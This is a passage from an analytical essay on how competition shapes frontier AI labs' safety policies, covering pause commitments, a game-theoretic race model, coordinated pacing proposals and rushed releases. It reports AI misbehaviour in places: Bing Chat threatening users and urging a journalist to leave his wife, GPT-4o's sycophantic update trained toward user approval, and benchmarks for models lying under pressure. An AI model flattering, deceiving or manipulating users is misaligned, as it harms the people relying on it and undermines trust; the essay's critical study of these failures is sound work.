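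Meta's framework sorts models into critical, high, and moderate or lower risk. Its rule for high-risk models is safety-first, because Meta can release one only after confirming that safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) disclosed that the model had reached the high-risk threshold before safeguards were applied. Meta added several layers of protection, judged them sufficient and released the model.

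Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, a column whose author is engaged to an Anthropic employee, complains that Zuckerberg never explains how he would handle "a harm we can't iterate our way out of". Meta's framework partly answers this, because it specifically covers catastrophes that are immediate or cannot be remedied. But Meta decides for itself whether its safeguards are good enough, and for critical models it promises to protect the weights only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". The framework also gives the release decision to the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk, and mentions the board only as a general overseer.

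The July report credits preparedness, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), alignment and security teams, but it is hard to judge their size or influence from their names. Opinion inside the company is also divided. Platformer notes that Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research, signed a petition in July asking the US government to develop a way to slow AI down. The Future of Life Institute credits Meta with a more detailed framework, but criticises the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and otherwise suppressing dissent.

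xAI was slower to publish rules. In February 2025, xAI (2025) issued a draft framework that covered only models it had not begun to develop, and promised an update within three months. The update took six. In the meantime xAI released Grok 4 without a published safety report, although it had committed at a summit in Seoul to be open about its risk assessments, Fortune (2025) reported. xAI did not respond to the magazine's questions.

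xAI's August 2025 framework had the merit of setting numerical limits. One allowed xAI to release a model that was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark for lying under pressure. AI Lab Watch, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. The limit is also a very low standard for everyday honesty.

In January 2026, Common Sense Media, which rates technology for families, called Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable" in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), citing poor age checks and failures of content moderation. Norman Mu, who had led xAI's safety team, announced his departure in February. In April, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covered weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. The Future of Life Institute still found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, no tests of automated AI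 research, and no procedure connecting xAI's thresholds to its release decisions.

xAI revised its framework on June 30, after the institute had finished collecting evidence. By its own account, xAI now evaluates models before wide deployment and proceeds only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a margin for safety. This supplies the missing connection on paper. However, xAI promises a full risk assessment only once a year, and says it "may" run smaller evaluations when it releases an updated model.

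Mistral had published no framework when the institute reviewed it. Its CEO, Mensch, says that the American safety debate has been a cover for rivals' "negligence" and that Mistral will not slow down (Constantin, 2026, *A cover for the negligence*). He also warns businesses that depending on closed models gives the providers "immense leverage" over them. The Next Web's *Mistral CEO warns closed AI models give providers ‘immense leverage’* points out that Mistral sells the alternative, but adds that this doesn't make him wrong.

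A company behind the frontier could reasonably argue that its models need fewer precautions. According to The Next Web, Mensch conceded in mid-2026 that Mistral did not yet have the best language models. But that argument is hard to reconcile with his testimony about Mythos. If Mistral's models can find the same flaws as Mythos, the company has the same reasons as Anthropic to test them for misuse and publish the results. If they can't, withholding Mythos may have kept a valuable capability from attackers.

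## Whether competition overrides a lab's culture

Some critics think a lab's philosophy matters much less than the market it competes in. In this view, rivals and investors determine how much safety work a lab can do, whatever its staff believe. A lab that spends six months on tests its competitors skip will lose customers and struggle to raise money and keep its researchers. Karpf has argued for years that the arc of any new technology "bends toward money", and he says that having a few lightly regulated companies race for market share and investors' cash is a recipe for the worst possible outcomes.

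Investors certainly have a lot of money staked on speed. Axios calls the AI construction boom the most expensive infrastructure bet in history and reports that a record one-third of American wealth is in shares that depend on it. Karpf notes that Anthropic was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion while its chief executive called for a slowdown.

If the critics are right, promises that barely slow a lab down should survive, while more demanding ones should weaken as competition increases. Pause commitments, in which a lab promises to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards aren't ready, are a good test because few promises could set a lab back more.

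### How a race can reduce safety

A race can make people take risks even if they sincerely want to avoid a disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) showed this with a simple mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, $c$, and chooses a level of safety, $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. After that, only the winner's precautions matter. Its AI succeeds with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.

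Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Two invented labs, Elm and Fir, have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5. Each knows the other's capability, and both have an enmity of 1. If Elm chooses a safety level of 0.6, its score is 0.2. Fir will then cut its own safety to just under 0.3 to overtake Elm, because a nearly 30% chance of success is better than the nothing it gets if Elm wins. To keep Fir from overtaking it, Elm has to cut its safety to 0.3, which raises its score to 0.5. Fir could then only tie, and only by taking no precautions at all. Elm wins, but with a 70% chance of causing a disaster, whereas it would have chosen complete safety if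 it had no rival.

More generally, if Elm leads by a gap of $\Delta$ and chooses safety $s$, Fir has to go just below $s - \Delta$ to win. Winning that way is worth about $s - \Delta$ to Fir, while letting Elm win is worth $s(1 - e)$. Fir has no reason to undercut Elm as long as

$$s - \Delta \le s(1 - e), \quad \text{which means} \quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

Elm chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition, up to a maximum of 1:

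| Elm's lead | Enmity | Elm's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |

When enmity between competitors is highest, the leader can take only the safety precautions its lead allows. Similarly, under Anthropic's current policy, the company must delay a sufficiently dangerous model when it has a clear lead, but not when the race is close and its rivals are careless.

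In the model, disaster usually becomes more likely when there are more rivals or when teams know more about capabilities. Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, and enmity is 1. For two teams, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a 0% chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if everyone knows everything. With five teams, the figures are 60%, 67% and 67%. A lab that can see a rival close behind knows exactly how much safety it has to give up to stay ahead, and public leaderboards now provide much of that information. But keeping capabilities secret makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs, as Armstrong and colleagues point out.

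### Where culture enters the model

Enmity measures how bad losing to a rival is compared with a disaster. A lab whose staff fear a disaster far more than defeat has low enmity, even if they dislike their rivals. Investors can raise a lab's enmity by making defeat ruinous.

Fir's enmity, not Elm's own, limits Elm's safety, because Elm has to give up only as much safety as it takes to discourage Fir. Culture therefore still matters under competition in this model, but a lab's safety depends on its rival's culture, sometimes more than on its own. This gives some support to Anthropic's hope of influencing other labs, since a leader can be more careful when its rivals become more cautious.

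The model also shows that describing a rival as intolerable can reduce safety. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", which amounts to high enmity towards those states. He may well be right about them, but in the model, the more two competitors dread each other's victory, the less safety the winner can maintain, whether or not the fear is justified.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that, unlike the teams in their model, real teams know one another's capabilities only roughly, feel differently about different rivals, and adjust their precautions as they go. Other omissions matter more for today's labs. The model has a single race with a single winner, whereas labs release a new model every few months and can lose customers or staff over a careless one. Precautions always slow a team down in the model, but Zuckerberg and Huang are partly right that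 customers will pay for an agent that does what they ask. The model also leaves out governments, which could require every team to be careful. Its units don't correspond to any known real quantity, since nobody knows whether a month of testing uses up 0.01 of a lab's lead or 0.1. The model explains how a race could undermine safety, but measuring the effect requires evidence about what labs have done.

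### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had protections that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if the protections weren't ready.

The promise always had an exception, and GovAI traces how the exception grew. At first Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor whose recklessness was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. After a revision in October 2024, it could do so if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also have pressed the US government to act. The exception was in a footnote, and Anthropic still wrote in its summary of the revision that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate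 safeguards.

Anthropic had committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. It now argued that the total risk from all developers matters more to society, and that stopping alone could increase that total.

GovAI reports two further reasons. Under the old policy, reaching a threshold had such burdensome consequences that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached one. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, also argued that some of the strictest security standards weren't currently achievable. Anthropic kept its existing protections but gave up a promise to add future ones, including security good enough to stop a state from stealing a model's weights. That level of security became a recommendation to the whole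 industry.

Both versions made some safeguards depend on what rivals do, but with different defaults. According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start from strong protections and could lower them if its competitors' were weaker, but it now starts from weaker protections and will strengthen them if its competitors do so or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its conditions applies. The default matters most in those cases, because uncertainty used to be a reason to keep safeguards and is now a reason not to add them.

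Critics regard the change as a broken promise. According to GovAI, people complained that Anthropic had made the commitment look more binding than it was and not corrected that impression. A pause would have been expensive, so it would have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and GovAI thinks it could have prompted governments to act. A report that describes a risk as unacceptable but justifies releasing the model would not have the same effect.

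GovAI's researchers reacted badly at first to Anthropic dropping its promise to pause, but later defended the change as realistic. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise but use the exception, which would tempt it to understate the risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks, which they preferred. They had never expected Anthropic to pause, so they felt little had been lost.

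The realists are probably right that the old promise would not have survived a hard test. But that supports the critics' complaint, because Anthropic had let people rely on the promise for more than two years. Realism also doesn't explain everything Anthropic left out. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could have guaranteed minimum staffing for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of very capable models. Neither measure would have put the company far behind its rivals.

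Later events give some support to the argument about incentives. In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had reached its threshold for automated AI research, which under version 3.0 did not oblige it to stop. Anthropic might have found this much harder to declare if a pause had followed automatically, but the declaration also mattered less because it had so few consequences.

Anthropic says it changed the policy because of competition, before competition had forced it to make a choice in practice. This supports the view that competition limits what a lab will promise, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic's existing protections got worse.

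### What the other labs promised

Companies other than Anthropic have also promised to pause. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Mistral, committed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. Each company would set its own thresholds, so a lab could keep its commitment without pausing by setting them high.

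OpenAI promised in its 2018 Charter to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project had compatible values and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. In the race model, this amounts to merging two teams, which Armstrong and colleagues recommend as a way to reduce the risk, but OpenAI decides whether a rival's values qualify.

In its first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, OpenAI undertook not to release a model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards, and not to continue developing one whose risk remained "critical". The April 2025 revision kept a halt at the Critical threshold. But OpenAI also added a clause on what it calls marginal risk. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires for that kind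 of capability. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and may then make the change only if:

- it judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The requirement to tell the public is the most useful of these conditions, because it would let outsiders challenge OpenAI's reasoning. The comparison with the other developer offers much less protection. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 10 and a careless lab released a dangerous model with a score of 1, OpenAI could in principle drop from 8 to 2 and still meet this condition. Every other lab with a similar clause could do the same. The clause would stop labs from undercutting one another to zero, as they can in the race model, but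 the least careful company to release such a model would set the floor.

OpenAI would argue that its filters can't stop a terrorist who can get the same help from a careless rival's model. This is a good argument when the two models are interchangeable, but if OpenAI's model is more popular or slightly more capable, it could still reach people the rival's model wouldn't.

Google DeepMind's commitment was weaker from the start. In May 2024 it wrote that if a model reached a warning level before the protections were ready, the lab would pause release or development, or take other steps such as more precise testing. In February 2025 it added that its adoption of some protections might depend on other organisations adopting similar ones. The current version of the commitment also lets Google judge its security partly by what other developers do.

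In its first framework, published in February 2025, Meta said it would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk and would not release one that posed a high risk. In its 2026 framework, Meta promises to protect the weights of critical models only as far as is commercially practicable, so competition can affect how much it spends on security.

Between October 2024 and February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all widened or added policy conditions that refer to their rivals, roughly as the critics would predict. But labs don't always do the least their policies allow. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed some of their training without waiting for a joint agreement. Both were near the front of the field, where labs have the most room for caution under the race model. Meta's behavior is harder to reconcile with that model, because it delayed its Muse agent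 over safety while trying to catch up.

### Slowing down together

If competition prevents any lab from slowing down alone, the obvious remedy is for all of them to slow down together. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, sets out an early version of this idea. Labs would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause the relevant work and notify the others, who would pause similar work too. They would all resume once adequate precautions were in place. The labs could do this voluntarily or by contract, a shared auditor could run the tests, or the law could require the procedure. Competition law was a major obstacle because it restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

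On June 4, 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. Staff across the industry made a more cautious request in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), on July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

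The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and the number later reached 1,386. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) lists among them Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. These people know how much pressure their companies are under, so their agreement is strong evidence that the pressure is real. The claim is also convenient for them, because it makes the government responsible for the next step.

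The signatories didn't ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to didn't want a pause, but wanted the option of slowing down later with a third party's support. OpenAI, which helped shape the letter's language according to Axios, was similarly noncommittal, saying publicly that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, defends the modest request, arguing that labs and governments can't improvise the necessary cooperation in a crisis. That is a good reason to build the tools early, but signing the letter required nothing of a lab and left it free to race in the meantime.

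*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed within a given jurisdiction. They suggest that the United States might start with domestic pacing before seeking an international agreement. They answer the objection that China would win by arguing that a domestic slowdown would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to imitate and less advanced methods to steal. This argument holds only to the extent that Chinese labs depend on American work. A lab close to the frontier with its own ideas would still gain ground.

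On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Better internal controls are worth having, but if each company polices itself, none of them gets the assurance it says it needs that the others will slow down too.

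OpenAI's own proposals contain a tension. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for international standards with common measurements and incident reporting. It also listed building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals, even though automated research is the development the letter's signatories most wanted to be able to pace. OpenAI sees the two aims as compatible because it plans to use the automated researcher to work on alignment. But a rival cannot easily tell whether such a system is working on alignment or on the next model.

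OpenAI became more specific on November 30. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with the limits rising as confidence in safety improved and human capabilities grew. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and decided to publish how its own scores had changed over time, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*.

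Labs need a common measure to agree on a threshold, but perplexity is an awkward choice on its own. Reinforcement learning can make a model far better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a model could become more dangerous while its perplexity score stayed the same. OpenAI would use other tests alongside perplexity. Perplexity also doesn't measure whether a lab's safeguards are adequate.

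Amodei proposed legislating a speed limit the same day, to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. This partly answers GovAI's complaint that a company so worried about collective action should push harder for regulation. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called the proposal a step in the right direction but far too small. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international deal. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to allow time for negotiations. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

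Even the American labs may find it hard to agree. Altman has described to staff three proposals the industry has discussed, but The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would have difficulty getting every frontier developer to accept the same one. Zuckerberg and Mensch have already spoken against an industry slowdown.

### Whether a conditional promise binds anyone

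Most of these commitments have the form "we will slow down if you do". The race model can show when such a promise would work. Suppose Elm still leads Fir by 0.3, but enmity is 0.5. Without an agreement, Elm chooses a safety level of 0.6. If both labs instead promise complete safety and keep the promise, Elm still wins and both are better off. But Fir could win by secretly cutting its safety to just under 0.7.

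| What happens | Value to Elm | Value to Fir |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Both keep the promise | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fir cheats and Elm doesn't notice | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| Fir cheats and Elm responds in time | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Fir gains by cheating only if Elm doesn't notice. If Elm would see the change and return to its old safety level, Fir does better by keeping the promise. Even selfish labs can therefore have reason to keep a conditional promise, if each can observe the other's precautions early enough to react. Knowing a rival's capabilities, however, makes the race more dangerous in this model.

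The labs' present promises mostly don't meet that condition. Anthropic's duty to match its rivals' precautions depends on all of them having a strong safety argument, so one secretive or careless lab is enough to free Anthropic from it. Anthropic also promises "a significant effort" to match a better safeguard that it could adopt at a similar cost, but not necessarily to delay anything for it. OpenAI's clause describes when OpenAI may lower its safeguards after a rival's release, but doesn't commit it to raising them when a rival becomes more careful.

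Nolan reports that experts see a need for neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules. Verification would be enough for labs that would rather see everyone slow down than gamble, but not for a competitor that considers losing as bad as a disaster. At an enmity of 1, Fir gets nothing if the agreement holds and Elm wins safely, so it loses nothing by trying to cheat, even if Elm is likely to catch it. Only a penalty from outside the race or a share in the winner's success would give Fir a reason to comply.

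## Releases made under time pressure

Competition affects a lab most directly in the last weeks before a launch, when executives have chosen a date and the testers haven't finished. Between 2023 and 2026, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a model or an update after shortening a check, changing a rule or setting aside a warning. As far as anyone knows, most of these decisions did little lasting harm, which makes them harder to judge, because the lab may have assessed the risk correctly or may have been lucky.

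### Bing Chat and Bard

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Microsoft and Google hurried to respond. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, launched Bing Chat on February 7, 2023. A user in India had already complained on Microsoft's support forum in November 2022 that a test version, called Sydney, was rude. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that OpenAI had advised Microsoft not to rush the model into Bing without further training.

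Within days of its launch, Bing Chat had threatened some users, and in a long conversation with Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* it told him it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft said it hadn't fully expected people to chat with a search engine for entertainment, and that very long conversations could confuse the model. On February 17 it limited conversations to five questions. The limit was quick and easy to introduce, so Microsoft could have started with it.

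Bing Chat ran on an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI didn't release under its own name until mid-March. Microsoft's customers began using the model while OpenAI was still preparing it for release, although people now remember GPT-4 for its six months of safety testing.

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, the day before Bing Chat appeared. An advertisement showed Bard making a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google opened Bard to the public on March 21. *Bloomberg* reported in April that employees who tried it beforehand had called it a pathological liar, and that some of its advice on scuba diving could have killed someone. According to *Bloomberg*, Jen Gennai, who led Google's responsible innovation team, overruled a risk evaluation in which team members had found that Bard wasn't ready. Gennai replied that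 she had added to the list of risks and passed the analysis to senior executives, who approved a limited "experimental" launch with guardrails and disclaimers.

### OpenAI's shrinking test periods

OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was the first big test of the company's Preparedness Framework. Three people familiar with the matter told *The Washington Post* that members of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. Testers compressed the work into one week despite complaints from employees. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

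OpenAI had prepared for the time pressure. In April a member of the preparedness team agreed on a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed the tests, lined up human evaluators in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results.

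The fallback plan is the best part of OpenAI's defence, because the company could have kept its launch date even after a bad result. But the plan could help only if a problem showed up within the week. OpenAI said that it "didn't cut corners", that it had held back some multimedia features for further safety work, and that it would allow more time in future. The preparedness representative also thought the week had been long enough, but told the *Post*: "After that, we said, 'Let's not do it again.'"

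Employees had expected GPT-4o to pass its safety tests, and it did. OpenAI published the system card in August, about three months after the launch. In it, the company rated the model "medium" because of its ability to persuade, and the framework allowed the release of models with that rating.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reported that testers had only days to evaluate o3, a new reasoning model. One tester called this "reckless" and thought OpenAI should be growing more cautious, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

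The report also included two criticisms of the tests. OpenAI had committed to customised tests for misuse, in which researchers train a model further on specialised material to find out how much it could help with, for example, a biological weapon, but it had run these only on older, less capable models. According to Outsource Accelerator, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the public deserved to know if the company wasn't keeping that commitment. OpenAI also ran some tests on checkpoints, which are unfinished versions of a model. A former member of its technical staff called it bad practice to release a different model from the one tested.

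OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that no agreed standard requires the extra training. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said automated tests had made the work faster and that the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. A few days later, OpenAI revised the Preparedness Framework to rely more on automated tests that can keep up with frequent updates, backed by deeper reviews, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains.

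Automation could account for much of the change. Once engineers have written a set of test questions, a computer can run thousands of them on a new model overnight, and results from earlier models show what to expect. The comparison with GPT-4 also exaggerates the difference, because OpenAI spent part of those six months improving the model's behaviour. But automation doesn't speed up a trial with human volunteers, or an expert's search for a danger that nobody has written a question about. A GPT-4 tester told the *Financial Times* that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. A few days of testing would have missed them unless the automated questions already covered them.

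### The update that flattered its users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. It praised users excessively, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and some of them relied on it for deeply personal advice.

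OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's flattery to changes in its training. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI rewards answers that score well on several measures, such as correctness and safety. The update added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which favoured agreeable answers because people often like being agreed with. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main measure, which had been limiting flattery.

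Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. That trial measured users' approval, so it could hardly have revealed that the model was seeking their approval. Some expert testers, who spend time with each new model to get a sense of how it behaves, said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone, and none specifically identified sycophancy. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process had no test for it.

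OpenAI therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against a few people's unease, and it chose to launch. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, considered that decision the biggest mistake in the affair (Willison, 2025). By Sunday, two days after completing the rollout, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

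OpenAI admitted that launching had been "the wrong call". Until then, it had used its tests for deception and false statements mostly to track progress, and they had not stopped launches. It promised to treat such problems as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement and users had rated the model well. This shifted some of the burden of proof from those who doubted a release to those who wanted it.

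OpenAI's account doesn't mention a deadline or a rival. The company had considered the update minor and hadn't planned to announce it. A routine release can evidently go wrong in the same way as a rushed one if people with vague but correct worries can't delay it.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025. The announcement, *Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025), called it Google's most intelligent model and also "experimental". Google did not publish a model card with it. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) recounts that Google had promised the White House in 2023 to publish safety reports for major new public models, and that it made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct that year and at the Seoul summit in 2024.

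Google said it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". According to All Global News' *Gemini AI Release vs. Safety Reports*, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said there was no model card because the release was experimental. A six-page card followed on April 16, with little about dangerous capabilities. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised a detailed report only after the whole model family became generally available.

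In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Kahn and Nolan (2025) report two explanations from Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank. Google might not have finished its tests, or might have adopted a policy of withholding the results until every user had the model. Google's statements fit the second explanation better. But Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* pointed out that without a model card, outsiders couldn't tell whether Google had done any safety tests. Google called the model "experimental", but by mid-April was making it widely available to American college students.

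The longer report on Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in late June, three months after customers began using the model. It disclosed that the model had set off DeepMind's early warning for help with cyberattacks but had not reached the critical level.

In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust". They asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, whatever the company calls the release. Google maintained that it had kept its promises. It also said that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested Gemini 2.5 (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). In April, Google had declined to say whether the institute had tested the model.

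Other companies also published safety documentation late or kept it brief that spring. OpenAI published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after releasing it. It also declined to write one for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", although it advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which had one.

### Anthropic's security standard

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025. It had clearly outperformed its predecessor on some tests related to chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic could no longer rule out that it would significantly help someone with basic technical training to make such a weapon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) requires the company to treat a model as having this capability if it can't rule it out. The model then needs a set of protections called ASL-3, which include strong defences against theft of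 the weights by anyone short of a state.

Version 2.2 had taken effect only eight days before the launch, and it narrowed the theft requirement. Anthropic no longer had to be able to stop theft by employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. The board had to approve this change, as it did other changes to the policy. Anthropic described it as minor and argued that theft by such an insider adds little to the danger from amateur weapon-makers. Critics replied that someone might steal a valuable model for other reasons, and it could then spread to anyone. They also pointed out that nobody outside the company knew how many employees the exception covered. The change was large if the exception covered most of the technical staff.

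The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that Anthropic couldn't have met the old standard by the launch date. The company may have had temporary measures in place, which the policy allowed. If Anthropic needed more time, it could have kept the old standard, said that its defences against insiders were unfinished and explained what it was doing in the meantime. That would have been more embarrassing than changing the wording, but much easier for outsiders to interpret.

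In Anthropic's favour, it listed the change publicly. It also applied the rest of ASL-3 without having established that Opus 4 needed it, which it described as erring on the side of caution. Nobody has reported a theft of the weights.

### The staff survey for Claude Opus 4.6

By February 2026, Anthropic's automated tests could no longer show that its newest model was safely below the threshold for automating AI research. That threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the company relied mainly on qualitative impressions of the model and a survey of employees. After the usual internal review, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision.

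Sixteen employees answered the survey. The key question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace such a researcher within three months. Five initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

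METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found serious weaknesses in this evidence. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all sixteen employees had put the chance at 40%, the survey would have recorded unanimous agreement that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic also told employees on the form that it would use their answers to rule the stricter standard in or out, and asked about abilities "we don't expect to see". It followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, and one of the five never directly withdrew the original answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the record on that last point.

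METR also doubts that people can judge how much AI helps them. In an earlier METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had cut their working time by about 20%, when the tools had lengthened it by 19%. Anthropic employees' estimates of their own gains from Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700%, according to figures from the system card quoted by lifearchitect (2026) in *The Memo*.

METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of science. The evidence from public use came only after the release, so Anthropic didn't have it when it decided to release the model.

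Anthropic acknowledged in the system card for Opus 4.6 that, under time pressure, it had used the model to debug the software that was testing it. Outside testers had only days with the model. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, considered this too little time. The survey alarmed him, but he thought the decision to release was right and that every other lab's system was worse.

### How a departure becomes normal

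The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing seven people. The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints against hot gas. The design didn't allow for any damage to the rings. But after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one.

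They investigated the erosion, calculated that the ring could survive much worse, noted that a second ring stood behind it, and formally accepted the risk. Vaughan found that this pattern recurred for years. When a warning sign appeared, engineers acknowledged it and reviewed the evidence, managers accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Each safe return made erosion seem more ordinary, and they then compared the next, slightly worse case with the last one instead of with the original design.

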